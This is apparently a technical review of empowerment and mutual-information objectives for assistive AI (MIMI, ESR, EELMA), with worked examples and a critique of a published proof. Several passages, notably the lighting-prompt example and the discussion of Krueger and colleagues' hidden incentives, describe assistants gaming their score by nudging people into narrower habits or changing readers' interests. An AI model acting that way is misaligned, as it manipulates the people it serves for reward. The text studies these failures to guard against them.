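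Later research has not settled on one remedy. *COLLIE* (2026) notes that mutual information alone can produce static behavior, and lists three responses: collecting data with a separate exploration method, adding a reward for entropy, and removing the anti-exploration term. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) uses the form H(S) − H(S|Z), which directly rewards variety in the states. But Yang and colleagues argue that this form is also biased when a learned model estimates how likely each state is under a skill, because the model predicts new states poorly and the reward therefore favors small variations on familiar ones. To avoid this, they first learn a few patterns of behavior from human demonstrations, then train each pattern only on whether it completes the task.

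The original bound is still in use. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) trains several decoders, each on a different part of the robot's observations, and *UpSkill* (2026) applies mutual-information skill learning to language models.

### From an agent's skills to a person's habits

The bound works the same way mathematically when a person takes the actions. A decoder trained mostly on someone's habits will tend to recognize their unusual actions poorly, so the estimate will understate the influence of those actions. An assistant rewarded according to the estimate would then score better when the person sticks to familiar behavior. If developers keep retraining the decoder on recent behavior, the effect can reinforce itself, as it did when agents learned how often to use each skill.

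In DIAYN, training directly adjusts the policy that produces the behavior, so any bias in the reward shapes what the agent does. But training an assistant adjusts only the assistant, which can exploit the same bias only if it can influence the person, such as by changing a default.

The entropy term also needs more care with a person, because it changes with their habits. DIAYN fixes the label probabilities, so the entropy is known to be log₂ N. Suppose a developer assumes that someone uses four actions equally often, when they always use the same one. The decoder learns to predict that action with certainty, and the formula gives 2 + 0 = 2 bits, although the true value is 0. The estimate is then no longer a lower bound, and someone who always repeats one action gets the highest possible score.

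The disagreement bonus is also harder to justify when applied to a person. It works for an artificial agent because the agent can go to an unfamiliar state and collect data there. An assistant with the same bonus would earn reward for getting a person to do things the decoders can't yet interpret, whether or not the person wanted to do them. A developer could instead use disagreement only as a warning that the estimate is unreliable, and not treat a low score for an unfamiliar action as evidence that it has little effect.

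## The mutual-information interface (2022): a score that rewards consistent commands

The methods described so far rewarded regular behavior only as a side effect, if at all. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) reward it on purpose, because they take consistent commands as a sign that a device is easy to use.

Their system, the mutual information-maximizing interface (MIMI), translates a person's raw signals into a machine's actions. The signals might come from a webcam or from the arm muscles of someone with a prosthetic hand. MIMI has no labels for what each signal means, no feedback on success and no information about the person's goal. Reddy and colleagues compare this to first contact with extraterrestrials, who clearly want something but share no language with us.

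Training repeats four steps:

1. Choose settings for the interface, at random to begin with.
2. Let the person attempt their own tasks for 10 episodes, and record each command along with the state before and after it.
3. Calculate a score from these records.
4. Fit a statistical model that predicts the score from the settings, and use it to choose the next settings to try.

The person learns too, so each score depends partly on how they have adapted to the interface.

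### Two kinds of information in one score

Let X be the person's command, S the state in which they send it and S′ the state that follows. The score is the mutual information between the command and both states, which splits into two terms:

I(X; S, S′) = I(S; X) + I(X; S′|S)

The second term is effective empowerment, or how much the command reveals about what happens next in a given situation. Reddy and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because a keyboard with scrambled keys gives a typist as much influence over the text as a normal one. The first term is supposed to tell the two keyboards apart:

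I(S; X) = H(X) − H(X|S)

Here H(X|S) is the uncertainty about the command once the state is known. It falls when a person responds more consistently to the same situation, which raises the first term. Reddy and colleagues reason that people with a confusing interface press things at random when short of time, or try one command after another to see what works. People who understand the interface know which command they want. *LIMIT* (2023) applies a similar idea to interfaces that convey hidden information to a person, and trains them so that the person's actions correlate with that information.

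Written out in full, the sum is

[H(X) − H(X|S)] + [H(X|S) − H(X|S, S′)] = H(X) − H(X|S, S′)

H(X|S) cancels, which leaves the overall variety of commands minus how uncertain an observer who sees both states would be about which command the person sent.

Whether consistency raises the score therefore depends on the interface. If each command always produces its own distinct result, the score is H(X). A person who becomes more consistent within each situation but keeps the same overall mix of commands then gets the same score. If they use fewer different commands, each equally often, the score falls.

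When the interface is noisy, an observer can't always work out the command from its result, but can still guess it from the person's habits. If the person becomes fully consistent while keeping the same overall mix of commands, the score rises by H(X|S, S′), the remaining ambiguity about the command. The reward for consistency is therefore largest when the interface responds least reliably.

This causes a problem for the keyboard example. A scrambled keyboard still links each key to one character, so the exact score is H(X) for both keyboards. A confused typist who hits random keys probably uses the keys more evenly, which raises H(X). Confusion therefore lowers the first term but raises the second, and the exact score could favor the scrambled keyboard.

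### When commands do nothing

Reddy and colleagues saw that an interface rewarded for consistency could bring H(X|S) down to 0 by frustrating a person until they always send the same command, whatever the state or task. Their safeguard is H(X), the overall variety of commands. If someone only ever sends one command, H(X) is 0, so the score is 0 too.

But the safeguard measures variety across all situations, and a person's commands can vary widely overall even if they never vary within any one situation. Suppose a lamp shows red or green equally often, and a person always squeezes their hand on red and opens it on green. The interface ignores both gestures and moves a cursor left or right at random. The two gestures are equally common, so H(X) is 1 bit, the most that two commands allow. The color determines the gesture, so H(X|S) is 0. The score is therefore 1 bit, even though the person has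 no control over the cursor.

The table compares this interface with one that always obeys and one that obeys three-quarters of the time and otherwise does the opposite. All values are in bits.

| Interface | How the person acts | State and command | Command and next state | Score | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | Either gesture at random | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always obeys | One gesture for each color | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
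| Always obeys | Same gesture every time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Obeys three times in four | Either gesture at random | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Obeys three times in four | One gesture for each color | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Ignores commands | Either gesture at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores commands | One gesture for each color | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Once the person uses a fixed gesture for each color, all three interfaces score 1 bit, so training does not favor the one that works. With the unreliable interface, adopting this habit raises the score from 0.19 to 1 while effective empowerment falls from 0.19 to 0.

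These values are exact, so the problem doesn't come from the estimator. Training would also reward an interface for encouraging the habit, because it scores each interface on the commands people send while using it. It remains uncertain whether an interface can cause such a habit.

The failure also requires the recorded state to determine the command. People usually have goals that the interface can't detect. Suppose a person squeezes their hand when they want the cursor to go left, and their goal is unrelated to the lamp. The first term is then 0, so an interface that doesn't respond to the squeezes scores 0 and one that follows them scores 1, as Reddy and colleagues intend. The score is less trustworthy when behavior depends mainly on circumstances the interface can detect. A disconnected button at a crossing would score highly if a pedestrian pressed it whenever the signal was red and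 never when it was green.

### How people respond to an interface

MIMI relies on the assumption that people become erratic when an interface works badly for them. This assumption has some support. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) warn in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* that consistently ignoring a person's input can make that input worse, because people use the results of their actions to correct themselves.

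But the same paper also describes people becoming more predictable when they get help. Four people flew a drone that had to land on a pad with its camera facing a particular object. On their own, they tended to send commands at a constant rate throughout the flight. With a copilot that took over whenever they pressed nothing, they first turned the drone toward the object and then let the copilot land it. This sensible division of work would also raise MIMI's first term. If the two stages were equally long and the state showed which was under way, always steering in the first stage and never in the second would contribute at least 1 bit.

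Research on prostheses also suggests caution about treating consistency as proof of control. *Classification Performance and Feature Space Characteristics in Individuals With Upper Limb Loss* explains that users must learn to produce muscle patterns that are consistent and easy to tell apart. But it describes the relationship between these patterns and performance as complex and not fully understood.

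An earlier simulation shows how narrowing can happen when there is no task. *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces* (De Santis, 2021) models a person and an interface that adapt to each other. The simulated person receives more reward when a larger share of each movement affects the device. De Santis notes that this person is likely to learn degenerate solutions, such as always moving along one line when two dimensions are available. Movement along the line can earn the full reward, so the person gains nothing by using the second dimension. De Santis added a term to preserve the variety that a real task would normally require.

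A University of Washington team also studied how an interface affects real users, who controlled a cursor with their forearm muscles, and published the results in 2026. *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026) reports that properties of the interface could shape or nudge what users did. One of the researchers suggested using this in rehabilitation, to draw out movements that are hard to ask for directly.

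However, Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, argues that the Washington experiment can't separate a change in the user from a change in the situations the user faces. The researchers estimated each user's behavior from how their muscle signals related to the positions of the cursor and target. When the interface changes, those positions change too, which can alter the estimate even if the user responds as before. Waggoner proves that different patterns of user behavior can produce identical estimates, and suggests adding small random changes to the interface to tell them apart.

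The same ambiguity affects MIMI's first term. Someone with a fixed gesture for each color scores 0.47 bits if the lamp is red nine times in ten, and 1 bit if red and green are equally common. A higher score therefore does not prove that a person's habits have changed. An interface that could influence which situations came up might also raise its score without changing the person's habits.

### The score in past data

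Reddy and colleagues first tested the score on 540,000 timesteps of data from four earlier projects. The data covered five tasks: typing by eye gaze, two tasks controlling a simulated robot arm by gaze, and two sets of Lunar Lander games played on a keyboard. In each task, people had used at least two interfaces, and the researchers knew how well the users had performed.

The score is a learned lower bound on the mutual information. To avoid keeping people waiting during live training, Reddy and colleagues fit its neural networks for only 1,000 steps, which is usually too few for an accurate value but, they argue, enough to rank interfaces. They calculate the final score on data held back from fitting, so the networks can't raise it by memorizing examples. Stopping early could still bias the score toward regular behavior if the networks learn it faster than varied behavior.

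The average rank correlation between score and performance was 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. When Reddy and colleagues averaged over users, the interface with the highest score also performed best in every task. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because the typing data had only three conditions and one of the lander datasets had only two.

Some of this evidence doesn't bear on consistency. In the typing data, every attempt starts from the same blank state, so the state carries no information about the command and the first term is 0. The correlation of 0.45 there therefore reflects only the second term. In the lander data, the recorded state is only the horizontal position, so a pilot who responds reliably to height or speed could look inconsistent. Reddy and colleagues report the two terms only as a combined score.

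One lander dataset, from the 2018 paper, at first gave a strong negative correlation. In that study, 12 people played with and without a copilot. When a command is predicted to turn out much worse than the best option, the copilot substitutes the closest acceptable action. People crashed less and landed successfully more often with it. But because the copilot overrode many of their commands, those commands revealed little about what the lander did next, so the interface with the copilot scored lower.

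Reddy and colleagues responded by replacing the next state with a later one. When they extended the gap to 1,000 steps, the maximum length of a game, the correlation became positive. They explain that the copilot reduces a pilot's influence over the next moment but, by preventing an early crash, increases it over the rest of the game. The first term doesn't involve the later state, so apart from estimation error, the improvement must come from the second term.

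Reddy and colleagues could see which gap worked because they already knew how well people had performed. In a new setting, the designer would have to know whether the person cares about the next moment or the end of the episode. The researchers call this the main limit on the method's generality.

### Learning to use a rotated mouse

The next test trained interfaces while people used them. Twelve participants used a mouse to move a cursor from the center of a screen to a random target, while the interface rotated their mouse movements by a hidden angle. Each participant tried five random angles and up to 30 more that MIMI proposed.

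MIMI's interfaces brought people much closer to the target than random ones did, and the rank correlation between score and performance was 0.87. Training usually ended with an angle near 0 degrees, which is a normal mouse, or near 180 degrees, which is a reversed one. Participants could cope with a reversed mouse by doing the opposite of what they normally did, and one participant called 90 degrees the hardest. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants agreed significantly more that the system improved over time when using MIMI (5.83) than when using the random interfaces (3.33). Their agreement that they felt in control did not differ significantly (4.92 for MIMI and 4.08 for the random interfaces).

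The results fit the idea that people find some interfaces easier than others even when they all offer the same options, but they don't establish that consistency caused the higher scores. If the cursor faithfully follows the rotated mouse, an observer can work out the command from the movement at any angle, so the exact score is H(X) and consistency within a situation cancels out. The scores could have risen because people used a wider range of commands, because they spent less time stuck at the edge of the screen, where different commands can have the same result, or because the new data was easier for the networks to learn.

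As training went on, people's paths to the target became straighter. They wandered and corrected much less but could still reach every target, so this kind of narrowing seems harmless.

The study was also unlikely to produce the harmful kind. Every rotation responds to every command, so the interface in the lamp example was not among the options. The random targets also kept commands varied by requiring participants to move in many directions. Someone using a device at home chooses their own goals and might stop pursuing those the interface makes awkward.

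### The missing left thruster

Reddy and colleagues also trained MIMI to let someone play Lunar Lander with hand gestures. A webcam measured the distances from the thumb to the other four fingertips, and the interface converted these into commands for the main engine and the side thrusters. After 200 episodes, the player usually avoided crashing and occasionally landed successfully.

In the final interface, touching the index finger to the thumb fired the right thruster, and curling all the fingers slightly fired the main engine. Touching the ring finger to the thumb fired the left thruster and the main engine together. No gesture fired the left thruster alone. Reddy and colleagues consider this acceptable because the player can descend without tilting by alternating between the index-finger and ring-finger gestures.

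For landing, that seems right. But a player could not fire the left thruster without slowing their fall. The keyboard version of the game has six actions, which combine left, right or no side thruster with the main engine on or off. If each has a distinguishable effect, losing one reduces capacity over a single step from 2.58 bits to 2.32. Over many steps the loss could be smaller, since other sequences of thrusts may bring the lander to the same places.

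This is a loss of outcomes in the sense used earlier, not a change of habit, because the interface gave the player no way to fire the left thruster alone. Nothing suggests that MIMI removed an action the player once had, since it started from random settings and some random interfaces never fired the side thrusters at all. The missing action may just reflect a short search, because 200 episodes at 10 per interface allow only about 20 attempts. The interface was also a linear formula with eight adjustable numbers, which limits how well it can match comfortable gestures to separate actions.

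The only player was the first author, who knew what the system was designed to maximize. Other people might have made different gestures or objected to the missing action, so this trial can't show whether MIMI tends to remove options. But the score provides little incentive to restore an option that a player has learned to do without. Capacity would count the left thruster as soon as a gesture could fire it alone, while MIMI's score would count it only if the player used that gesture.

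## Empowerment via Successor Representations (2024): influence measured under the person's own policy

MIMI's score combined effective empowerment with a separate reward for consistent commands. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Vivek Myers, Evan Ellis and colleagues dropped the consistency reward and trained assistants on effective empowerment alone, using a method they call Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR). Habits can still raise this score, even when it is estimated without error, because erratic later actions can erase the effect of the present one.

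### A discounted sum of influence

At each step t the world is in a state s_t, and the person and the assistant each choose an action. ESR compares the person's action A_t with a later state S⁺, which lies K steps ahead. K is random, and equals k with probability (1 − γ)γ^(k−1), where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, the later state is the very next one 10% of the time and lies 10 steps ahead on average. The assistant tries to maximize

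total score = E[ Σ γ^t I(A_t; S⁺ | s_t) ]

where E is the average over what happens when the person follows their current policy and the assistant follows its own. The sum gives the assistant a reason to bring about situations in which the person will have influence later. When Myers and colleagues trained an assistant to maximize only the present step's score, it did far worse in a gridworld.

The 2024 paper measures influence under the person's own policy rather than capacity because an assistant can sample only what people currently do. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call capacity "potential empowerment" and trace the distinction between it and the realized quantity to Philippe Capdepuy's 2011 thesis. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) explains that potential empowerment rates a state, while effective empowerment rates a set of policies from that state.

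*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) extends the rule that effective empowerment cannot exceed capacity to people who react to what they see along the way. According to *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026), estimators like ESR's may give a very weak bound on the maximum.

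### A switch and a habit

Suppose a switch can be up or down. At each step, a person flips it with probability p and otherwise leaves it as it is, and their choice always takes effect.

The score depends on how much of the present choice survives until the later state. Each further step flips the switch with probability p, which multiplies the remaining link by 1 − 2p. Averaging over the random delay gives

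a = (1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − 2p))

which is 1 if the present choice fully determines the later position and 0 if it has no effect. The later position differs from the present one with probability (1 − a)/2 if the person keeps the switch now, and (1 + a)/2 if they flip it. The table shows the results for γ = 0.9, with information in bits. The last column replaces the person's present choice with an even mix of keeping and flipping, which is the most informative mix here, but leaves their later choices alone.

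| Chance of flipping | Entropy of each choice | a | ESR score per step | Score with the best mix now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.034 | 0.094 |
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.042 | 0.210 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.030 | 0.611 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.000 |

Someone who flips half the time scores 0.007 bits. Their next choice randomizes the position, so their current choice affects the later state only if that state happens to be the very next one. Someone who flips one time in ten scores almost five times as much because the effects of their choices last longer, even though each choice has less than half the entropy. The score peaks at about one flip in 25 choices, then falls to 0 for someone who never flips.

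These values are exact, so a better estimator would not remove the effect. The example also differs from the coin toss in the hall, where the person gained by dropping an action that added only noise. Here each action has a certain, distinct result, and the person gains by using one of them less.

ESR's score favors habits that preserve the effects of earlier actions, and predictability alone doesn't raise it. Someone who flips nine times in ten is as predictable as someone who flips one time in ten, but scores only 0.0009 bits. Because the delay is random, an observer can't tell whether an even or odd number of flips has followed.

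A longer horizon strengthens this preference. When γ is close to 1, the score is roughly proportional to (1 − p)/p, unless p is tiny. At γ = 0.99, someone who flips one time in ten scores about eight times as much as someone who flips half the time, and the ratio approaches nine as γ rises further.

The score is arguably right to credit a person who sets a switch and leaves it alone with more lasting influence over it. Someone who turns on the heating and leaves it on affects the evening's temperature more than someone who keeps changing their mind. But people may also flip a switch often for good reasons, such as needing light to read and darkness to watch a film. If the recorded state doesn't include those reasons, the formula treats the later flips as noise. A household that stopped adjusting the lights could then score higher even though the lights suited it less.

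Maximizing over the present action alone makes the problem worse (last column of the table). The value rises from 0.007 bits at p = 0.5 to 0.094 at p = 0.1, and someone who will never touch the switch again gets the full 1 bit. The 2005 definition avoids this by maximizing over the whole sequence of actions. The person could always choose a final position and leave the switch there, so capacity is 1 bit in every row.

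Garg and colleagues try to recover such a maximum from recorded data. Their method learns a set of skills that lead to states as distinct as possible, and it predicts the effects of those skills from single recorded transitions. In a simulated maze, its estimates were highest at junctions and low in dead ends, even though the method never acted in the maze. The maximum doesn't depend on a person's habits, but like other methods that learn from records, this one may misjudge actions the person has given up. It also penalizes straying from recorded actions.

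### A picture that fits only the most informative policy

Myers and colleagues explain their objective with a geometric picture. Each action leads to its own distribution over later states. If we draw each distribution as a point, the points mark out a shape. The paper states that mutual information equals the distance from the person's average distribution to the furthest point:

I(A; S⁺ | s) = max over a of D_KL( P(S⁺ | s, a) ‖ P(S⁺ | s) )

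Here D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. On this account, an assistant that raises effective empowerment widens the range of futures the person can reach.

The equation holds only when the person's policy achieves channel capacity. Its right-hand side is the largest contribution d(a) of any action, whereas mutual information is the average contribution.

The picture comes from *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which applied it to algorithms that maximize information by choosing how often to use each skill. Ji and colleagues prove the equality for that optimal choice, but a person going about their day has no reason to choose their actions that way.

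For someone who flips the switch one time in ten, each decision to keep it contributes 0.004 bits and each flip contributes 0.307. The picture would give a score of 0.307 bits, but the actual score is the average over all the person's choices, which is 0.034 bits. For someone who flips it one time in 100, each flip contributes 2.9 bits, almost 100 times the score.

The difference is greatest for someone who always makes the same choice. A person who always goes left in the hall scores 0, although the room on the right is still open and the shape is as large as before. The formula gives an assistant no reward for preserving an option the person never uses, even though the picture suggests that the assistant will preserve it.

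### The theorem about reward

Myers and colleagues also connect their objective to how well people achieve their goals. They assume that a person chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the future reward the person can expect after an action. The number β sets how strongly they favor better actions. If J is the person's average reward, Theorem 3.1 states that for γ close enough to 1,

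√(total score) ≤ (β/e) · J

where e is about 2.718. A high score would then guarantee a certain level of reward.

The theorem assumes that every way of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the states is equally likely. Most people care about far fewer states than this implies. According to the appendix, other distributions of goals would generally require a correction favoring states people are more likely to value. Ji and colleagues later proved that without such a correction, a state can have arbitrarily high mutual information and still offer almost no help with the rewards that matter.

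The theorem also assumes that reward drives the person's behavior, so it doesn't cover someone who leaves a switch alone because they have forgotten about it.

The first step of the proof is that if every state remains reachable, the present action has almost no direct effect on the distant future. The action and the later state are still related, because both depend on the person's goal. The information they share can't exceed what the action reveals about that goal.

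In this limit, the score measures a correlation due to a hidden cause, as in the umbrella example, rather than influence. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study a related quantity, which they call goal revelation: the information that the whole course of events gives about the person's goal. They prove that an interface can be rewired so that every goal produces the wrong outcome without changing this quantity. An observer could still work out the person's goal from what happened.

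The next part of the proof bounds how much an action can reveal about a goal. If the values Q lie between 0 and 1, a person's choices can differ from uniform by at most (β/e)² nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). This bound is correct, but the proof then replaces it with ((β/e) × expected reward)². Since the expected reward is at most 1, this is a stronger claim, and it doesn't follow from the first bound.

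The claimed limit fails in a small example with four actions and four equally likely goals, each of which gives a reward of 1 for its own action and 0 for the others. With β = 1, the person picks the right action 47.5% of the time. The mutual information between action and goal is then 0.118 nats, which exceeds the limit of 0.031. The proof also caps the entropy of a sequence of K actions at log(K|A|), where |A| is the number of available actions. There are |A|^K such sequences, so the cap should be K log |A|.

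The theorem might still hold, but the published proof doesn't establish it. Even if it holds, it may guarantee very little, because a lower bound near 0 is compatible with almost any reward. For a person who flips the switch half the time, the total score is 0.072 bits at γ = 0.9 and 0.0072 bits at γ = 0.99, and it approaches 0 as γ approaches 1.

Ji and colleagues prove a different bound for an agent that learns several skills and then picks the best one once it knows the reward. They stress that a higher bound doesn't imply a higher reward. In their example, one starting point leads reliably to two places, and another leads less reliably to three. The first has higher empowerment, but the second gives a higher average reward when all places are equally likely to be valuable.

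### Estimating the score by matching actions to futures

ESR can't compute the score directly, because it doesn't know the person's policy or the probabilities of later states. It trains three neural networks that turn their inputs into lists of numbers, called representations:

- φ(s, a_R, a_H) represents the present state together with the assistant's action a_R and the person's action a_H.
- φ′(s, a_R) leaves out the person's action.
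- ψ(s⁺) represents a later state.

The networks learn from a matching task. ESR draws N examples from its records, each with a present state, the actions taken there and a state that followed. The networks must match each present with its own future among the N futures. If x_i represents present i and y_j represents future j, training maximizes the sum over all examples of

log [ exp(x_i · y_i) / Σ_j exp(x_i · y_j) ]

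along with the same expression in the other direction, which matches futures to presents. This is the InfoNCE objective, and methods of this kind are called contrastive because they compare true pairs with false ones. ESR trains φ and φ′ in this way, each paired with ψ.

With enough data, φ · ψ approaches the logarithm of how much likelier the later state is after this state and these actions than it is in general, up to a constant. The product φ′ · ψ approaches the same quantity without the person's action. Subtracting one from the other gives the assistant's reward:

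r = (φ − φ′) · ψ(s⁺) ≈ log [ P(s⁺ | s, a_R, a_H) / P(s⁺ | s, a_R) ]

The general probability of the later state cancels, and what remains is how much the person's action changed the odds.

For someone who flips the switch one time in ten, an ideal estimator would give these rewards:

| Present choice | Later position | Reward in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Same | 0.08 |
| Keep | Different | −0.15 |
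| Flip | Different | 0.93 |
| Flip | Same | −1.00 |

The average, weighted by how often each case occurs, is 0.034 bits. The assistant earns the most when the person does something unusual and the effect lasts, and loses the most when the effect disappears.

Training then repeats three steps:

1. Let the person and the assistant act together, and store what happens.
2. Update the three networks on the stored examples.
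3. Update the assistant's policy with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, using r as the reward.

The assistant doesn't need to know the person's goal, but it must observe their actions, which Myers and colleagues acknowledge is a limitation. They also found that leaving the assistant's action out of the networks' inputs made learning harder, especially in gridworlds with many blocks.

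### What happens when the baseline is out of date

The stored examples include older behavior, so the networks can lag behind a person who is changing. The effect is easiest to see in the hall with two rooms, where going left or right has a certain result. The numerator of the reward is then always correct, and only the baseline, P(s⁺ | s, a_R), can be out of date. The average reward becomes

exact mutual information + D_KL( new outcomes ‖ old outcomes )

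Ji and colleagues use the same identity in a proof. The added term is never negative, so an outdated baseline makes the score too high whenever the mix of outcomes changes.

Suppose the networks learned from a person who went left nine times in ten.

| New behavior | Exact value | Average reward with the old baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Left 90%, right 10% | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Always left | 0 | 0.15 |
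| Left and right equally | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| Always right | 0 | 3.32 |

If the person follows the old habit even more often, the reward falls from 0.47 bits to 0.15. If they switch entirely to going right, the formerly rare action, it rises to 3.32 bits, although a person who always goes right has no effective empowerment. This artifact therefore rewards a change of habit. The skill-learning decoders discussed earlier usually had the opposite bias, because they scored unfamiliar behavior too low.

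The extra reward disappears once the networks catch up. But an assistant that could keep moving a person from one habit to another might keep earning it. Garg and colleagues note that fresh data corrects such errors when training continues in the environment, but not when a system learns only from old data.

Another limit of the matching task is that its objective can't exceed 0, which corresponds to matching every pair with certainty. Mutual information is usually estimated by adding log N to the average for one direction, where N is the number of examples, so the estimate can't exceed log N. With 256 examples, that is 8 bits, however much information the pairs share.

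This ceiling applies to the training objective and not to the reward, which is a difference between two products, but it can still make the reward less accurate. In a large environment, the present state alone may be enough to pick out the right future from the batch. Both φ and φ′ then perform almost perfectly, so they learn little more from training about what the person's action adds. This need not favor habits in particular, but it could hide a loss of influence.

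### Results with simulated people

Myers and colleagues first tested ESR in the block-moving gridworld from the AvE study. With two blocks, ESR learned more slowly than AvE but ended with a similar reward. On harder versions with five, seven and ten blocks, ESR did significantly better than AvE. It also outperformed two methods that try to infer what the person wants.

The second test used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The simulated person was a policy trained by imitation, and the assistant's input was an image of the kitchen. The table gives the average reward in each kitchen.

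| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

ESR had the highest reward in all three. It beat a random assistant by about 20% to 40%, and the random assistant beat the other two methods in the cramped room. The estimate is therefore good enough to train a useful partner for these simulated cooks.

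In one episode in the ring-shaped kitchen, the ESR assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot, then added another onion to the same pot, even though a second pot was already nearly full. This help made the person's first choice matter more. It would be less welcome if the person wanted to change their mind, because the assistant would already have committed both of them to the first pot.

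The experiments don't settle whether ESR encourages habits. Myers and colleagues report the rewards the pairs earned, which can rise whether a person's actions become more or less varied. They acknowledge that real people may behave differently from simulated ones.

"Empowerment via Successor Representations" discusses a different safety concern: maximizing empowerment may conflict with goals that limit a person's options. For example, a family that has a child can no longer travel as freely, and the paper says an assistant shouldn't stand in the way of that choice. The switch example shows that effective empowerment can also have the opposite fault, rewarding a loss of flexibility that nobody chose.

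### Whether training would credit a change in the person

Suppose an assistant controls a home's lighting and can add a confirmation prompt to the switch. The person flips the switch half the time without the prompt but one time in ten with it, because confirming is a nuisance. Adding the prompt raises the total score from 0.072 bits to 0.344, while capacity stays at 1 bit because the person can still confirm.

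The exact quantity rises, and in this example the assistant can cause the change. Whether the assistant would learn to add the prompt depends on how training assigns credit.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides useful terms for this question. It studies learning systems that change the data they will later receive, such as a news recommender that makes its readers easier to predict. An incentive for a behavior is present if the behavior would improve the system's performance. The incentive is revealed if the system would learn the behavior given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. A system may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive, perhaps because the behavior is hard to learn.

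ESR's objective gives the assistant an incentive to add the prompt, and having the assistant optimize only its immediate reward may not remove that incentive. The immediate reward compares the person's present action with a later state, so it depends on what the person does later. If the prompt leaves the person's present choice even but makes their later choices steadier, the immediate reward rises from 0.007 bits to 0.094. Such an assistant could therefore receive credit for the prompt, as long as the networks learn what tends to follow it.

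An improvement is harder to trace back to the prompt when it comes from a longer-term change in the person. If someone gradually becomes less willing to touch the switch, the recorded state may look the same before and after. The assistant's learned estimate of future reward would then be the same in both cases.

Krueger and colleagues found that such obstacles can fail. In one test, an agent chose at each step whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered its reward by half a point immediately but raised it by a full point at the next step. The researchers trained the agent to maximize only its present reward, so it should always have defected. With a simple learning method, it did. But when an outer process repeatedly copied the best performers from a large population of agents, the agents often learned to cooperate, because this process could select for the delayed benefit.

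Another shortsighted method, Q-learning, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs without any outer process. An agent that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so cooperation coincides with the reward from the previous step. An assistant that shows the prompt regularly could benefit from the same kind of correlation, because its prompts would occur mostly with people who are already used to them and whose actions therefore score higher.

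Developers can also create an outer process unintentionally. If they run several versions of an assistant for a month and keep the highest-scoring one, they may select the version that changed its users the most. Krueger and colleagues saw a similar effect in a simulated news service. Selection among recommenders improved accuracy faster but also changed readers' interests faster and more. For a given accuracy, the additional change appeared only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that weaker systems can look safe because they haven't yet learned the strategy.

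Another way to weaken the incentive is to compute the score with a fixed model of behavior. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to raise a simulated user's effective empowerment while a bystander moved around the same grid. In one condition, the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps. An assistant that tried to infer the user's goal reduced the bystander's influence in 96% of layouts, but the one trained on empowerment did so in only 27%. The researchers suggest that the empowerment-trained assistant had little reason to freeze anyone, because its score was computed as if the bystander moved at random.

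A fixed model of the user could likewise remove the reward for changing the user's habits. But the score would then describe the model and become less accurate as the real user changed. The simulated people in this study didn't learn from the assistant's behavior, and the researchers leave adaptive people to future work.

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, in which several learners rotate among copies of an environment so that none stays to benefit from the changes it made. For a home assistant, this could mean separately trained assistants taking turns in the same household. Swapping greatly reduced the unwanted behavior in the simple tests but did not work well in the simulated news service. Krueger and colleagues also point out that removing an incentive to change people does not give a system a reason to leave them as they are. An assistant with no incentive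 to create habits could still create them by accident.

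## Language-model agents (2025–2026): higher scores with fewer distinct actions

The ESR experiments didn't measure how varied people's actions became, but Song and colleagues measured both estimated influence and variety of behavior in the same sessions. Their subjects are language models that play text games, browse websites and operate customer-service software. The results therefore can't show how a person would respond to an assistant, but they show how a score of this kind changes when a repertoire shrinks.

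### Estimating influence from transcripts

EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents) estimates an agent's effective empowerment from a record of what it read and did. A language model trained for this purpose turns each piece of text into a short list of numbers. Networks then match each present state with the future that followed it, as in ESR, once with the agent's action included and once without it. The estimate is the average difference between the two results.

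Song and colleagues checked the estimates in two games small enough that they could calculate effective empowerment by counting how often each action led to each later state. In a gridworld, the agent walks among boxes on a 5-by-5 grid. In the Tower of Hanoi, it moves four disks between three rods and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one, which allows 81 arrangements. EELMA ranked the states in a similar order to the count-based calculation, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. In the gridworld, its estimate was lowest when fixed boxes confined the agent to two squares, higher when the agent had a way out, and highest when it could push the boxes.

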